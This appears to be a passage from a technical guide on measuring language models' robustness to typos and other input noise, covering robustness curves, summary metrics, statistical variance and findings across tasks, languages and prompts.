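The control and the model trained at 20% break even when 25% of messages are garbled. At that share, the company would do better with the model trained at 10%, which loses 1.5 clean points instead of 4 and still gains 9 under noise. Testing only one training strength can make noise tuning seem not worth doing when a milder version would have helped.

If the company has a limit on clean loss, it can draw a vertical line at that limit and take the highest point to its right. With a limit of two points, that is again the model trained at 10%. A point close to the line is risky, because another training run might put it on the other side. Training each model with three or more random seeds and plotting every run shows how much the points move. If the runs at 5% and 10% overlap, the company has no evidence for preferring one to the other and should probably choose 5%, the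 milder setting.

The chart needs redrawing for every test strength that matters, because the choice of model can depend on it. When Tao and colleagues tested the larger Qwen model on news topics, the control scored 76% both on clean text and with 10% of the characters replaced. The noise-tuned model scored lower on both, at 72% and 73%. With 30% of the characters replaced, however, the noise-tuned model scored 66% and the control 61%, which makes the noise-tuned model a defensible choice despite its lower score on clean text.

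The chosen model's development scores are probably too high, because luck usually contributes to its lead. The company should therefore run it and the control once on the untouched test set and report those scores.

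## Drawing, summarising and comparing robustness curves

An evaluator who has scored two models at every strength can easily tell which is better if one curve lies above the other throughout, but curves often cross. In the invented example below, strength is the share of characters replaced.

| Strength | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, accuracy (%) | 90 | 84 | 70 | 50 | 35 |
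| Model B, accuracy (%) | 80 | 78 | 72 | 60 | 50 |

If straight lines join the points, the curves cross at a strength of about 0.175, where both models score 73.5%. Model A is more accurate below that strength and model B above it.

The vertical axis should show the raw score. If it shows retention, both curves start at 100% and B's stays above A's from there, which hides both A's ten-point lead on clean text and the point where the curves cross. A dot and an interval at each tested strength show where there is data and where the line only joins neighboring points. It also helps to mark the floor, the range of strengths that occur in use and, for a noise-tuned model, the training strength.

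### Six ways to summarize a curve

People who compare many models usually want one number for each. The table shows six common summaries for A and B, some with two settings.

| Summary | Model A | Model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop at 0.1 (points) | 6 | 2 | B |
| Retention at 0.1 | 93% | 98% | B |
| Mean area up to 0.3 | 74.7 | 73.3 | A |
| Mean area up to 0.4 | 66.6 | 68.8 | B |
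| Strength at which accuracy falls to 75% | 0.164 | 0.150 | A |
| Strength at which accuracy falls to 70% | 0.200 | 0.217 | B |
| Area while accuracy is at least 75% | 13.8 | 11.7 | A |
| Area while accuracy is at least 70% | 16.4 | 16.6 | B |
| Decay rate, from the scores at 0 and 0.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 | B |

As in the company's example, retention doesn't show the starting level, and neither does the absolute drop. At 0.1, B looks better on both measures, although A is six points more accurate. Comparing errors instead of scores exaggerates B's apparent advantage. A's error rate at 0.1 is 1.6 times its clean error rate, while B's is only 1.1 times, although A still makes fewer errors.

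The mean area is the average height of the curve up to a maximum strength $M$. With scores $A(s_i)$ at strengths $s_0 = 0$ to $s_N = M$, the usual approximation is

$$\bar A(M) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{A(s_i)+A(s_{i-1})}{2}\,(s_i - s_{i-1})$$

For model A up to 0.3, this is the average of 87, 77 and 60, or 74.7. The result depends heavily on $M$, the strength at which the range ends. A has the larger area if $M$ is below about 0.34, and B does if it is higher, so an author who has already seen the curves can choose $M$ to favour either model.

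The mean area also treats every strength as equally common. If 60% of messages are clean and 25%, 10%, 4% and 1% have noise at the four strengths respectively, the expected accuracy, weighted by these shares, is 84.4% for A and 77.6% for B. Even a rough estimate of the shares makes this weighted average more useful than the mean area.

The strength at which accuracy falls to a set level describes only one point on the curve. A does better if that level is above 73.5%, where the curves cross, and B does better if it is below. Measuring the drop from each model's own clean score has the same problem as retention. A loses five points at a strength of 0.08 and B at 0.15, although A is more accurate at both strengths. If a curve never falls to the chosen level, the evaluator should report "above 0.4" instead of 0.4.

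*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (McCoppin, Dawson and colleagues, 2023) combines area with a minimum useful accuracy. It counts the full area under the curve, but only up to the point where accuracy first falls below the minimum. This makes sense if nobody would use the model below that accuracy, but the choice of minimum can change which model scores highest. In tests on image classifiers, an ordinary model scored highest when the minimum was above about 95%, a model trained against weak attacks when it was between 85% and 95%, and models trained against stronger attacks when it was lower.

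The minimum should be based on the consequences of errors in use. When no such figure is available, McCoppin and colleagues suggest defaults of 75% for two classes, 40% for five and 25% for ten. These defaults ensure only that a model clearly beats guessing, which is a much weaker requirement than being useful.

Their approximation also needs closely spaced strengths. It sets every score below the minimum to zero before joining the points, which adds the area under a sloping line after the last acceptable score. In the invented example, with a minimum of 70%, it gives A 19.9 and B 19.0, which reverses their order in the table. The table's figures avoid this error because they use an estimate of where each curve crosses the minimum.

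### What a decay rate can hide

Tao and colleagues fit retention with an exponential curve:

$$\frac{A_s}{A_0} = a\,e^{-ks} + (1-a)$$

Here $k$ is the decay rate and $1-a$ is the share of the clean score that remains under very strong noise. For nine sentence-embedding models, $a$ was about 1, so $k$ alone described the curve. The decay rate ranged from 1.41 to 1.57 for word deletion and from 5.68 to 8.70 for character noise. At those rates, deleting nearly half the words or replacing about a tenth of the characters halves the score.

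For the decoder-only models, $a$ ranged from 0.53 to 0.75, and when $a$ varies, comparing $k$ alone can be misleading. Suppose one model has $a = 0.6$ and $k = 5$, and another has $a = 1$ and $k = 3$. The first decays faster but retains more at every strength above zero. At a strength of 0.1, retention is 76% against 74%, and at 0.5 it is 45% against 22%. Tao and colleagues therefore rescale the curves to remove $a$ before they compare rates. That is reasonable for studying how models respond to noise, but it removes information that someone choosing a model needs.

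An exponential also falls fastest at the start, whereas A and B fall fastest between 0.2 and 0.3. Calculating A's decay rate from its clean score and its score at 0.1 gives 0.7, but using the score at 0.4 instead gives 2.4, so the decay rate for such a curve depends mostly on which perturbation strengths the evaluator tested.

Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, show how badly this kind of rescaling can go wrong. They added Gaussian noise to the inputs of small networks trained on five datasets. At each noise strength, they estimated the error that a network would stay below in 95% of noise draws, then divided it by the network's error on clean inputs. They fitted S-shaped curves to the results and rescaled each curve to run from 0 to 1. Their robustness index is the average share of the noise range over which one network's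 rescaled curve lies below the others.

| Dataset | Noise at which error doubles | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer deaths | 0.055 | 0.99 |
| Flu vaccination | 0.073 | 0.66 |
| Breast cancer | 0.303 | 0.40 |
| Heart disease | Above 1 | 0.28 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.153 | 0.17 |

The index is a poor basis for choosing between models. Its rescaling removes the size of a network's loss in performance and keeps only how early the loss occurs as noise increases. As a result, the cancer-deaths network ranks first even though its error doubled at the lowest noise level, while the heart-disease network ranks fourth even though its error had not quite doubled at the strongest. The networks also do different tasks, and the two with the highest index had only 31 data points each, which were used for both training and testing.

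### Correcting for guessing

On a multiple-choice test with $m$ options, a model that knows nothing still scores about $c = 1/m$. If a model knows the answers to a share $\kappa$ of the questions and guesses evenly on the rest, its accuracy is $\kappa + (1-\kappa)c$. Solving for $\kappa$ gives the score corrected for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{A_s - c}{1-c}$$

If A and B were answering questions with four options, correcting for chance would lower A's score at a strength of 0.4 from 35% to 13%, and B's from 50% to 33%. Retention would fall from 39% to 15% for A and from 63% to 45% for B.

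The correction can't change which model leads at a given strength or where their curves cross, because it applies the same formula to both models' scores. It matters most when an evaluator compares tasks. When Tao and colleagues replaced 30% of the characters, the smaller clean-tuned model fell from 90% to 57% on film reviews, which have two labels, and from 67% to 46% on news articles, which have four. Uncorrected retention of 63% and 69% makes the damage look similar, but after correction the model retains only 18% on film reviews and 50% on news.

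Corrected scores are also less precise. With two options, the formula doubles both the score's distance from chance and its standard error. A score slightly below chance becomes negative, and the evaluator should keep it negative, because raising it to zero would bias averages upward. If a model defaults to one label, its measured floor is a better value for $c$ than $1/m$.

### How often the order changes

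The best evidence on crossings comes from research on adversarial attacks against image classifiers. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) compares training methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small color images in ten classes. The table gives the percentage of test images that a model misclassifies under at least one perturbation up to the stated size, where size is the largest change to any pixel value.

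| Maximum change | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Robust loss | Margins and adversarial training | Margins for several distance measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 60 | 38 | 43 | 42 | 54 |
| 4/255 | 99 | 68 | 57 | 63 | 74 |
| 8/255 | 100 | 92 | 73 | 84 | 91 |

Adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked images, has the lowest error at 1/255. At 8/255 it has the highest error of the four robust methods, though only by one point. All three perturbation sizes are within the range researchers normally use, so a paper that reported only one could reach a conclusion that another size would contradict. Risse and colleagues checked 22 recent papers and found that 12 gave results for only one size.

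They also prove that the order can change any number of times. For any two finite sets of perturbation sizes with no size in common, there are a data distribution and two classifiers such that the first has the lower error at every size in one set and the second has the lower error at every size in the other.

In the proof, all the data lie on a line and each classifier has a different cutoff. Points below both cutoffs belong to one class and points above both belong to the other, with none in between, so neither classifier makes mistakes on clean data. As the allowed perturbation grows, the first classifier misclassifies points just below the lower cutoff, and the second misclassifies points just above the upper one. These points can be spaced so that which classifier is more accurate changes as often as desired. Real data need not behave this way, but the proof shows that, without further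 assumptions, scores at a few perturbation strengths can't guarantee which classifier is more accurate at the strengths in between.

Robustness curves often cross in practice too. Scionis and colleagues, who argue for using full curves instead of a single standard strength, ranked 30 image classifiers at ten perturbation sizes. Under one measure of size, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking. Under another measure, all ten models for ImageNet, a larger image collection, moved at least two places.

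Some of these ranking changes probably occur at extreme perturbation sizes, where the scores are close together and small differences decide the order. For the measure of size that benchmarks use most, Scionis and colleagues observed only one pair of models swap ranks beyond the standard size. A single size can therefore give a usable ranking, but the evaluator needs the full curve to know whether it does.

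Their own ranking uses the area under the whole curve, up to the same limit for every model. By that limit, every model's worst-case accuracy has reached zero, so extending the range would add no area. Typos are different because accuracy under random noise usually levels off at a floor above zero, so every extension adds area. Subtracting the floor fixes this once both curves have levelled off, which A and B haven't done by 0.4. Even for curves that have levelled off, the area doesn't show whether a model is more robust to small perturbations or to large ones, as Scionis and colleagues point out.

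Training at one perturbation strength can also change the curve's slope near that strength. Risse and colleagues found that the curves of models trained on two sets of small grayscale images changed slope at about the perturbation size used in training. They suggest this could be a sign of overfitting, since training may have moved the decision boundaries just far enough to withstand perturbations of that size. An evaluator who tests a noise-tuned model only at its training strength could miss a steep fall in performance just beyond it. If training replaced 20% of the characters, the test should include levels such as 15%, 25% and 30%.

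### Items, noise draws and training runs

A score partly reflects which test items the evaluator has, which random errors the program draws and how the training run happened to turn out. Suppose an evaluator tests $T$ training runs of one method on the same $n$ items, with the same $K$ noisy copies of each item. The variance of the average score is then roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{draw}}}{nK} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{train}}}{T}$$

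The first term comes from differences in difficulty between items, the second from differences between noisy copies of the same item, and the third from differences between training runs. Adding noisy copies of each item shrinks only the second term. It can't show how much retraining would change the score, because every copy tests the same weights.

Suppose a model sorts 70% of noisy messages correctly, the item variance is 0.15, the draw variance is 0.06, and the standard deviation of scores across training runs is 1.5 points.

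| Messages | Noise draws | Training runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 500 | 10 | 1 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 1 | 3 | 2.2 |
| 1,500 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 |

Using ten times as many noise draws reduces the standard error by less than a tenth. An evaluator who redrew the noise repeatedly and reported only the spread of the results would report 1.1 points, less than half the actual standard error of 2.5.

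Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same point about test items. If one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52, the second isn't reliably better, even if each model always gives the same answers. A different set of 100 questions would typically shift either score by about five. Rerunning the models or retraining them with new random seeds can't reveal this variation, because the questions stay the same.

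*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) allows a rough comparison between the variation due to random seeds and the variation due to the choice of problems. The paper tested a trained model on 30 competition mathematics problems, with 32 answers per problem. Three evaluations with different random seeds gave scores of 44.6%, 46.5% and 44.2%, a standard deviation of 1.2 points. If the model solved each problem either always or never, its score would vary across different sets of 30 problems with a standard deviation of about nine points. That is an upper limit, but the real figure is probably several times 1.2 points.

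The same paper reports a standard deviation of only 0.3 points across three training runs. Three runs are too few to estimate the standard deviation well. If run-to-run differences follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for its true value is about 0.16 to 1.9 points.

### When one noise draw is enough

One draw per item is enough if redrawing the noise moves the score by much less than the difference the evaluator wants to detect. Tao and colleagues used one draw for most of their measurements because each curve averaged over at least 1,000 inputs, and they report that a new draw shifted the average by less than 0.3%. That limit can't hold for every score they use, because in their appendix they put the variation at about 2.3% for a correlation computed over 1,379 sentence pairs and about 7% with 50 pairs.

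Accuracy can also vary more than an average of smooth values, because each answer counts as 0 or 1. With the draw variance assumed above, redrawing the noise for 1,000 messages would move an accuracy of 70% by about 0.8 points. The evaluator can check this with little compute by drawing the noise three to five times at the strength where the curve is steepest.

Extra draws help more when the evaluator compares two models on the same items, because much of the variation in item difficulty then cancels out. Wang gives the example of two models that each solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. If their results are treated as separate samples, the gap between them must be about 11 points to be significant at the 5% level. Pairing the results by problem lowers this to about eight points, and averaging over many answers per problem as well lowers it to between two and four.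 Tao and colleagues likewise used ten draws per perturbation strength for their more sensitive comparison of models before and after training.

To get this benefit in a noise test, the evaluator should generate the noisy files once, one for each strength and draw, and give the same files to every model. If a typo makes a message unreadable, both models then receive the same unreadable message. For each item, the evaluator averages each model's score over the draws and subtracts one model's average from the other's, then puts the differences into the paired formula from the clean check. Like paraphrases, noisy copies of one message don't count as independent items.

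The evaluator can also apply the same noise draws to two models' embeddings if the models have the same tokenizer and embedding size, as a noise-tuned model and its clean-tuned control normally do.

The crossing and the difference in area also need confidence intervals, which the bootstrap can provide. It draws 500 messages at random from the original 500, with repeats allowed, and recalculates both curves, their crossing and the difference in area. Each drawn message keeps all its noisy copies and both models' answers. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values for each quantity gives its interval.

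The interval for the crossing between A and B would be wide. Wang finds that the standard error of a paired difference is often about the same as that of one model's score. With 500 messages, that error is about two points at a strength of 0.2, where B leads by two points. The interval for B's lead is about −2 to +6 points, so the true crossing could be on either side of 0.2.

A claim about a training method, such as "noise tuning helps", also needs several training runs. Suppose the evaluator trains three pairs of models, with the same random seed within each pair, and the noise-tuned model leads by 3.1, −0.4 and 2.6 points. The average lead is 1.8 points, but with only three pairs the 95% interval runs from −2.9 to +6.5. The evaluator could still recommend one of the trained models based on its own test results, but couldn't promise that retraining would produce an equally good one.

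### Reading the shape of a curve

A plateau is a stretch of the curve where the score hardly changes as the noise gets stronger. It may mean that the model is robust to the noise, but it also appears when the program has changed few inputs or when the model bases its answers on something other than the message. The achieved perturbation rate and the score on swapped messages help distinguish these cases.

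The scale of a plot can also make a stretch of the curve look flat when it isn't. Levene and Harris's fitted curve for handwritten digits levels off at about 31 times the clean error. The error has already nearly tripled by the knee, the bend where they consider the flat part to end.

A cliff is a steep fall in score between neighboring perturbation strengths. In Tao and colleagues' results, the larger clean-tuned model scored between 76% and 78% on news articles at every tested noise rate up to 20%, then 61% at 30%. They tested no rate in between, so the fall could be sudden or spread evenly across the gap. Testing a few more levels there would show which. The evaluator should also check that the drop isn't caused by a strict metric such as exact match.

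A robustness curve can slope gently even if the answer to each message switches from right to wrong at a single strength, because that strength may differ from message to message. If each level keeps the errors added at the level below, the evaluator can record the strength at which each message first fails. Sorting the messages by that strength may show that short ones, or those in one category, fail much earlier than the rest.

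A curve that levels off should do so near the measured floor. If it stays well above the floor, the perturbation has probably left useful information in the prompt. If it falls below it, the model may have stopped giving valid answers or may be defaulting to a rare label. Once both models have reached the floor, small differences between them have no practical meaning.

If scores rise as perturbation increases, the evaluator should first check the scoring, since adding errors to a message rarely makes it easier to understand. Faulty scoring probably explains why GSM8K scores rose as Alajrami and colleagues perturbed more questions. The evaluator should confirm that every perturbation level contains the same items and reference answers, then read some of the answers that changed from wrong to right. Scores can also rise when a growing share of answers is invalid and the program leaves them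 out of the average.

Some rises in a robustness curve are real, because a noise-tuned model may do best on inputs that resemble its training data. Tao and colleagues' smaller noise-tuned model scored 68% on clean news articles, 65% with 5% of the characters replaced, and 69% with 10% replaced. The four-point rise from 5% to 10% could be due to the training noise or to chance. Redrawing the noise at both levels would show whether the rise depends on the particular typos, and testing on new articles would show whether it depends on the articles chosen.

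## What a single robustness curve leaves out

A robustness curve plots performance against perturbation strength while everything else is held fixed, including the type of noise, the task, the language, the prompt and the model. Changing any of these can change how robust a model looks, and sometimes which of two models looks better.

### Training on one noise, testing on another

Tao and colleagues trained two copies of BERT-base to give related sentences similar embeddings. For one copy, they replaced half the training pairs with pairs made of a clean sentence and a character-noised version of it. At 10% character noise, that copy retained 59% of its clean score, compared with 52% for the other. The noise-trained copy also had a lower decay rate (6.2 versus 8.4), but its clean score was slightly lower. According to the paper, this training helped only against character noise. Another copy,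 trained on a mixture of character, word and keyboard noise, had a decay rate of 5.8 under character noise and was also robust to word noise.

Robustness to one type of noise doesn't necessarily carry over to another, although the paper gives no figures for these models under word noise. The training mixture also contained every type of noise in the test, so the experiment can't show whether mixed training helps against a type the models weren't trained on.

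The decoder-only models behaved differently. The table gives the average divergence between their clean and noisy predictions at a 10% rate, where lower is better.

| Noise in training | Tested on character noise | Tested on word deletion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Character noise | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Word deletion | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The last two rows are identical, which could reflect perfect transfer or could mean that the outputs have come to depend less on the input. The average also doesn't show the large differences between models, whose spread under character noise rose from 4.9% to about 12% after either kind of training.

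The best way to test transfer is to build a fuller version of this table, with accuracy in the cells. Each row is a model trained on one type of noise, and each column is a type of noise used in testing. At least one column should be a type that no model trained on. The invented company might get these results, with each perturbation applied at a 20% rate.

| Noise in training | Clean (%) | Characters replaced (%) | Words deleted (%) | Words replaced by sound-alikes, never in training (%) |
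|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 90 | 60 | 75 | 80 |
| Characters replaced | 86 | 72 | 74 | 77 |
| Words deleted | 89 | 61 | 81 | 80 |
| Both | 87 | 70 | 80 | 79 |

The company should compare each score with the control's score in the same column. Training on both types gains ten points under character noise and five under word deletion but nothing on sound-alikes, so the model has learned to handle two kinds of damage and shows no sign of a general tolerance for noise. Comparing scores across the row would be misleading. The model scores 79% on sound-alikes and only 70% under character noise because sound-alikes are easier, as the control's 80% on them shows.

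The unfamiliar type has to differ in kind from the others, so keyboard typos would be a weak choice because they are so similar to random character replacement. The model trained on both types should also be trained on the same total number of perturbed messages as the other two models, or the extra training could explain its results. A company with little computing time should add columns before rows, because a new column requires only another test run, while a new row requires training another model.

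### Tasks and languages

Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, at typo rates of 0, 10, 40 and 70%. Their prompts usually included three worked examples. They conclude that typos do the most harm in tasks that require reasoning. Qwen's average on school mathematics problems fell from about 40% to 27% at the highest typo rate, while its score on natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, hardly changed at 10%.

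That conclusion depends partly on ignoring guessing, which alone scores about 33% on the inference task because there are three possible answers. The next table shows how much of Gemma-3-4b's score above guessing remains in the study's results when the typo rate rises from 10% to 70%.

| Task | Guessing (%) | 10% typos (%) | 70% typos (%) | Points lost | Score above guessing that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
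| Natural language inference | 33 | 55.8 | 43.2 | 12.6 | 44% |
| Reading comprehension | 25 | 76.6 | 61.9 | 14.7 | 71% |
| School mathematics | 0 | 53.8 | 38.8 | 15.0 | 72% |

At least for this model, inference is the most robust task in raw points but the least robust, by a wide margin, after correction for guessing.

The mathematics result also depends on which words can contain typos. Zhao and colleagues left numbers intact. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, swapped adjacent characters in 10% of the words in similar problems and allowed swaps in numbers. Among problems that four open models had solved without typos, 77% of the answers became wrong if a swap changed a number, compared with 33% otherwise. Some of those failures probably come from invalid inputs, because turning 48 into 84 changes the correct answer.

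Language affects robustness as much as task does. The table shows the share of its clean score that each family lost at 10% typos, averaged over tasks.

| Family | English | German | Russian | Hindi | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | −2.0% (a gain) | 1.5% | 11.9% | 9.4% | 10.6% |
| Qwen | 5.6% | 4.0% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 17.5% |
| OLMo | 3.0% | 6.4% | 15.8% | 8.6% | 5.9% |

Gemma looks most robust in English and German, Qwen in Russian, and OLMo in Hindi and Bengali. OLMo's Bengali result means little, because its score on unperturbed inputs was only 20%. The paper describes English as consistently among the most robust languages. This holds for Gemma and OLMo, but Qwen lost less in German, French, Russian and Arabic than in English.

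Comparisons between languages are rough. The datasets don't all cover the same languages, so the averages mix different tasks. The simulated typos are also less realistic in some languages than in others. In Arabic, readers judged only 6 of 15 sentences with keyboard-based typos natural, slightly fewer than with typos that ignored the keyboard.

### Instruction tuning and model size

Zhao and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher than their base versions on clean text but often lost at least as many points at 10% or 40% typos. On the mathematics problems, the scores of Gemma's instruction-tuned models fell from around 48% to 33% at 40% typos. This is good evidence that instruction tuning doesn't protect a model from typos, but weaker evidence that it makes a model more fragile, because a model with a higher clean score has more points to lose.

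The same problem affects the comparison by model size. At 10% typos, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its clean score and the largest lost 3.7%, and the paper concludes that larger models are more robust. But these losses work out to 2.4 and 2.3 percentage points. The larger model lost a smaller share mainly because its clean score was much higher, 61% compared with 24%. In the Qwen family, the smallest and largest models both lost 5.7% of their clean scores.

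### The same noise with a different prompt

A few extra words in the prompt can shift a model's whole robustness curve. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted invisible characters after every character of a mathematics problem. A student who copied such a problem from an online exam into a chatbot would copy the invisible characters too. The perturbation's strength is the number of invisible characters inserted after each original character. They tested three prompts: a standard one, one with an instruction to remove the meaningless characters, and one with a worked example of removing them.

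| Prompt | Qwen3-30B, one inserted (%) | Qwen3-30B, two inserted (%) | Llama-3.1-70B, one inserted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 43.4 | 4.7 | 10.0 |
| With the instruction | 66.0 | 9.5 | 16.2 |
| With one example | 78.8 | 20.8 | 50.8 |

Both models scored about 94% on clean problems. Qwen's results are for its ordinary mode, without extended reasoning (the paper's text attributes the 78.8% figure to the reasoning mode, but its table doesn't). With the standard prompt, Llama seems almost unable to read the damaged text. Adding one example to the prompt raises its score fivefold, so much of its apparent inability to read was a failure to use the right approach. The study gives only one clean score per model, which doesn't show whether the longer prompts affect clean problems, so an evaluator who uses a longer prompt has to repeat the clean test with it.

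Warning a model about noise doesn't always help. When Zhu and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a noise-aware prompt, its accuracy fell by between 4 and 15 points in all four conditions, each tested on 100 questions. The smaller drops could be due to chance. The studies probably got different results because a model can skip inserted characters, which follow a regular pattern, but has to correct each typo separately. Asking the model to rewrite the text first did more damage on yes-or-no questions about a passage, where accuracy fell from 73% to 13% because the model changed parts of the passage that the question depended on.

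Examples of the task don't seem to have the same effect as examples of removing noise. Zhao and colleagues varied the number of worked examples from zero to five. The Gemma and Qwen models improved with up to three examples, but the gap between their performance on clean and noisy inputs hardly changed.

### Damage to the instruction

All these tests perturb the question, but an instruction can contain errors too. *Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) perturbed only the instruction, on three two-way classification tasks. A search program looked for the edits that lowered accuracy most. Misspellings reduced the models' accuracy by an average of 7.7% relative to the clean instruction, and replacing words with near-synonyms reduced it by 17.4%. Llama 3 with eight billion parameters lost 19.2%, while Flan-T5 Large, a smaller and older model,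 lost 5.9%.

These figures are close to a worst case, and the study doesn't grade the edits by strength, so the figures don't belong on the same plot as results for random typos. They also rest on fewer independent observations than the size of the datasets suggests. The study used six instructions per dataset, and each damaged instruction applies to every item in a test, so one that misleads the model can cause thousands of wrong answers. An evaluator who wants to know how instructions in general affect the score needs to test more instructions, and adding test items is no substitute.

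Asking the same model to repair the instruction first reduced the average loss by 42%, and using a model fine-tuned for the repair reduced it by 59%. But the fine-tuned model's training data included text damaged by the same two attack programs used in the test. This model was better than the untuned one at undoing word replacements but worse at undoing misspellings, even though it had trained on both.

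### Misreading the question or misformatting the answer

Agrawal and colleagues left label names such as "positive" and "negative" unedited, so a model couldn't lose a point just for copying a misspelt label. A low score under noise can still occur either because the model misread the question or because it answered correctly in the wrong form. Better training or spelling correction may help with misreading, while a more lenient scoring program is enough to fix the format problem.

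Zhuo and colleagues' results allow a partial separation. The researchers used a language model to sort Qwen's responses by whether Qwen wrote out the clean question before solving it. The table shows the percentage of all responses in each group, with one invisible character inserted each time.

| Prompt | Question restored, answer right | Question restored, answer wrong | Question restored with errors | Question not written out |
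|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.9 | 1.5 | 44.9 | 32.7 |
| With the instruction | 62.7 | 19.5 | 17.2 | 0.5 |
| With one example | 74.3 | 13.2 | 12.4 | 0.1 |

With the standard prompt, most failures came from responses that restored the question badly or not at all, but with the instruction, the largest group came from responses that had apparently restored it correctly. Qwen gets about 6% of clean problems wrong. Since 82% of responses restored the question, wrong answers among them should have made up about 5% of all responses, but they made up 19.5%.

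Formatting may explain some of the excess. The scoring program accepted only a whole number inside a particular marker, so "10,000" got no credit because of its comma. This rule did little harm on clean problems, but a model that has just written hundreds of words removing noise may be more likely to break it. Sorting errors could also contribute. The researchers used Qwen3-30B itself to judge whether a restored question was accurate, and it may have missed small errors such as a changed number.

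An evaluator can separate formatting errors from misunderstanding by scoring every response twice, once strictly and once with a program that accepts any clear statement of the right answer. The difference between the two scores at each noise level is the loss from formatting. If this difference grows with the noise, the strict curve exaggerates how much the model misunderstands. For a task with fixed labels, the evaluator can instead count the responses that contain no valid label. The evaluator still needs to read a sample of the wrong answers, because a response that breaks off early may look like a formatting error.

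### Changes inside the model

The output may also hide how noise affects a model's internal computations. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared six perturbations at rates of 0, 5, 30 and 50%. They looked for effects in the output, the hidden states, and the attention heads, which are the parts of each layer that carry information from one token to another. They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen models on 300 Wikipedia passages.

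Even the two measures of output gave conflicting results. Output divergence is the share of the generated text that changes. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how improbable a text is under the model, so higher is worse. The table shows GPT-2's results for four of the perturbations. On clean text, its NLL was 3.9.

| Perturbation | Divergence at 30% | Divergence at 50% | NLL at 30% | NLL at 50% |
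|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters replaced | 0.88 | 0.93 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Tokens replaced at random | 0.58 | 0.67 | 8.6 | 10.2 |
| Words replaced at random | 0.57 | 0.66 | 7.4 | 8.6 |
| Tokens shuffled | 0.39 | 0.51 | 6.0 | 6.9 |

Replacing tokens and replacing words changed the output almost equally, but token replacement raised the NLL more. Chan and colleagues interpret this as a difference between the generated text and the model's confidence. A simpler explanation is that the NLL, as they define it, covers the perturbed text itself. Nobody can predict a token drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000, and its average NLL is at least

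$$\ln 50{,}000 \approx 10.8$$

however good the model is. When half the tokens are random, they alone contribute at least 5.4 to the average of 10.2. The same reasoning explains why the NLL falls when the share of replaced characters rises from 30% to 50%. Heavy character noise breaks the text into tokens of one or two characters, which are easier to guess than whole words. An evaluator who plotted only the NLL would think the model was recovering while its output was still getting worse.

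Character noise and typos changed the hidden states most, and shuffling changed them much less. But misspellings change the number of tokens, so the comparison matched up tokens from different places in the text and probably exaggerated the change. For shuffled and randomly replaced tokens, where positions still match, the researchers restored the clean output of one attention head at a time. Restoring heads that tend to copy the tokens they attend to recovered more of the original output than restoring other heads. This may help explain how noise spreads through GPT-2, but it doesn't show that copying causes the recovery.

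Large internal changes don't always affect the answer. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) reports that the layers a perturbation changes most are generally not the ones where restoring the clean state recovers the right answer. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) reports that predicting which answers would become wrong required both the size and growth of the internal change and the model's margin on the clean question, meaning how clearly it preferred its answer. It makes sense to inspect answers with a narrow margin first, and measuring the margin requires only the model's output probabilities. Internal measurements are useful for finding out why a model fails, but claims about its accuracy still require measuring how often it answers correctly.

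### Larger and newer models

Most of the evidence on noise comes from open models that are small by current standards, and whether their results apply to larger ones depends on the measure. In Tao and colleagues' figures for the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, 10% character noise changed the predictions of larger models more, with divergence rising from 0.31 at 3 billion parameters to 0.36 at 72 billion. This may be because larger models are more confident, so that a changed prediction shifts more probability. Accuracy, however, fell less in a larger model when Zhuo and colleagues split clean mathematics problems into single-character tokens. The score of a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters fell from 59% to 24%, while that of one with 32 billion fell only from 96% to 93%.

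Outsiders have little access to closed models' probabilities, so published tests usually measure accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's models on inputs where 10% of words had one wrong character, and averaged the results over four benchmarks.

| Model | Clean (%) | Keyboard typos (%) | Swapped characters (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
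| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (open) | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |

GPT-5.4 lost more accuracy with reasoning than without it. This is surprising because Zhuo and colleagues' Qwen model did better with inserted characters when it reasoned at length (57.5% compared with 43.4%). GPT-5.4's scores are consistent with a test of 100 questions per benchmark, or 400 in all. At that size, the six-point difference between its two modes under keyboard typos is about the smallest that would be statistically significant if the runs were separate samples, so the result needs repeating before anyone turns reasoning off because of it.

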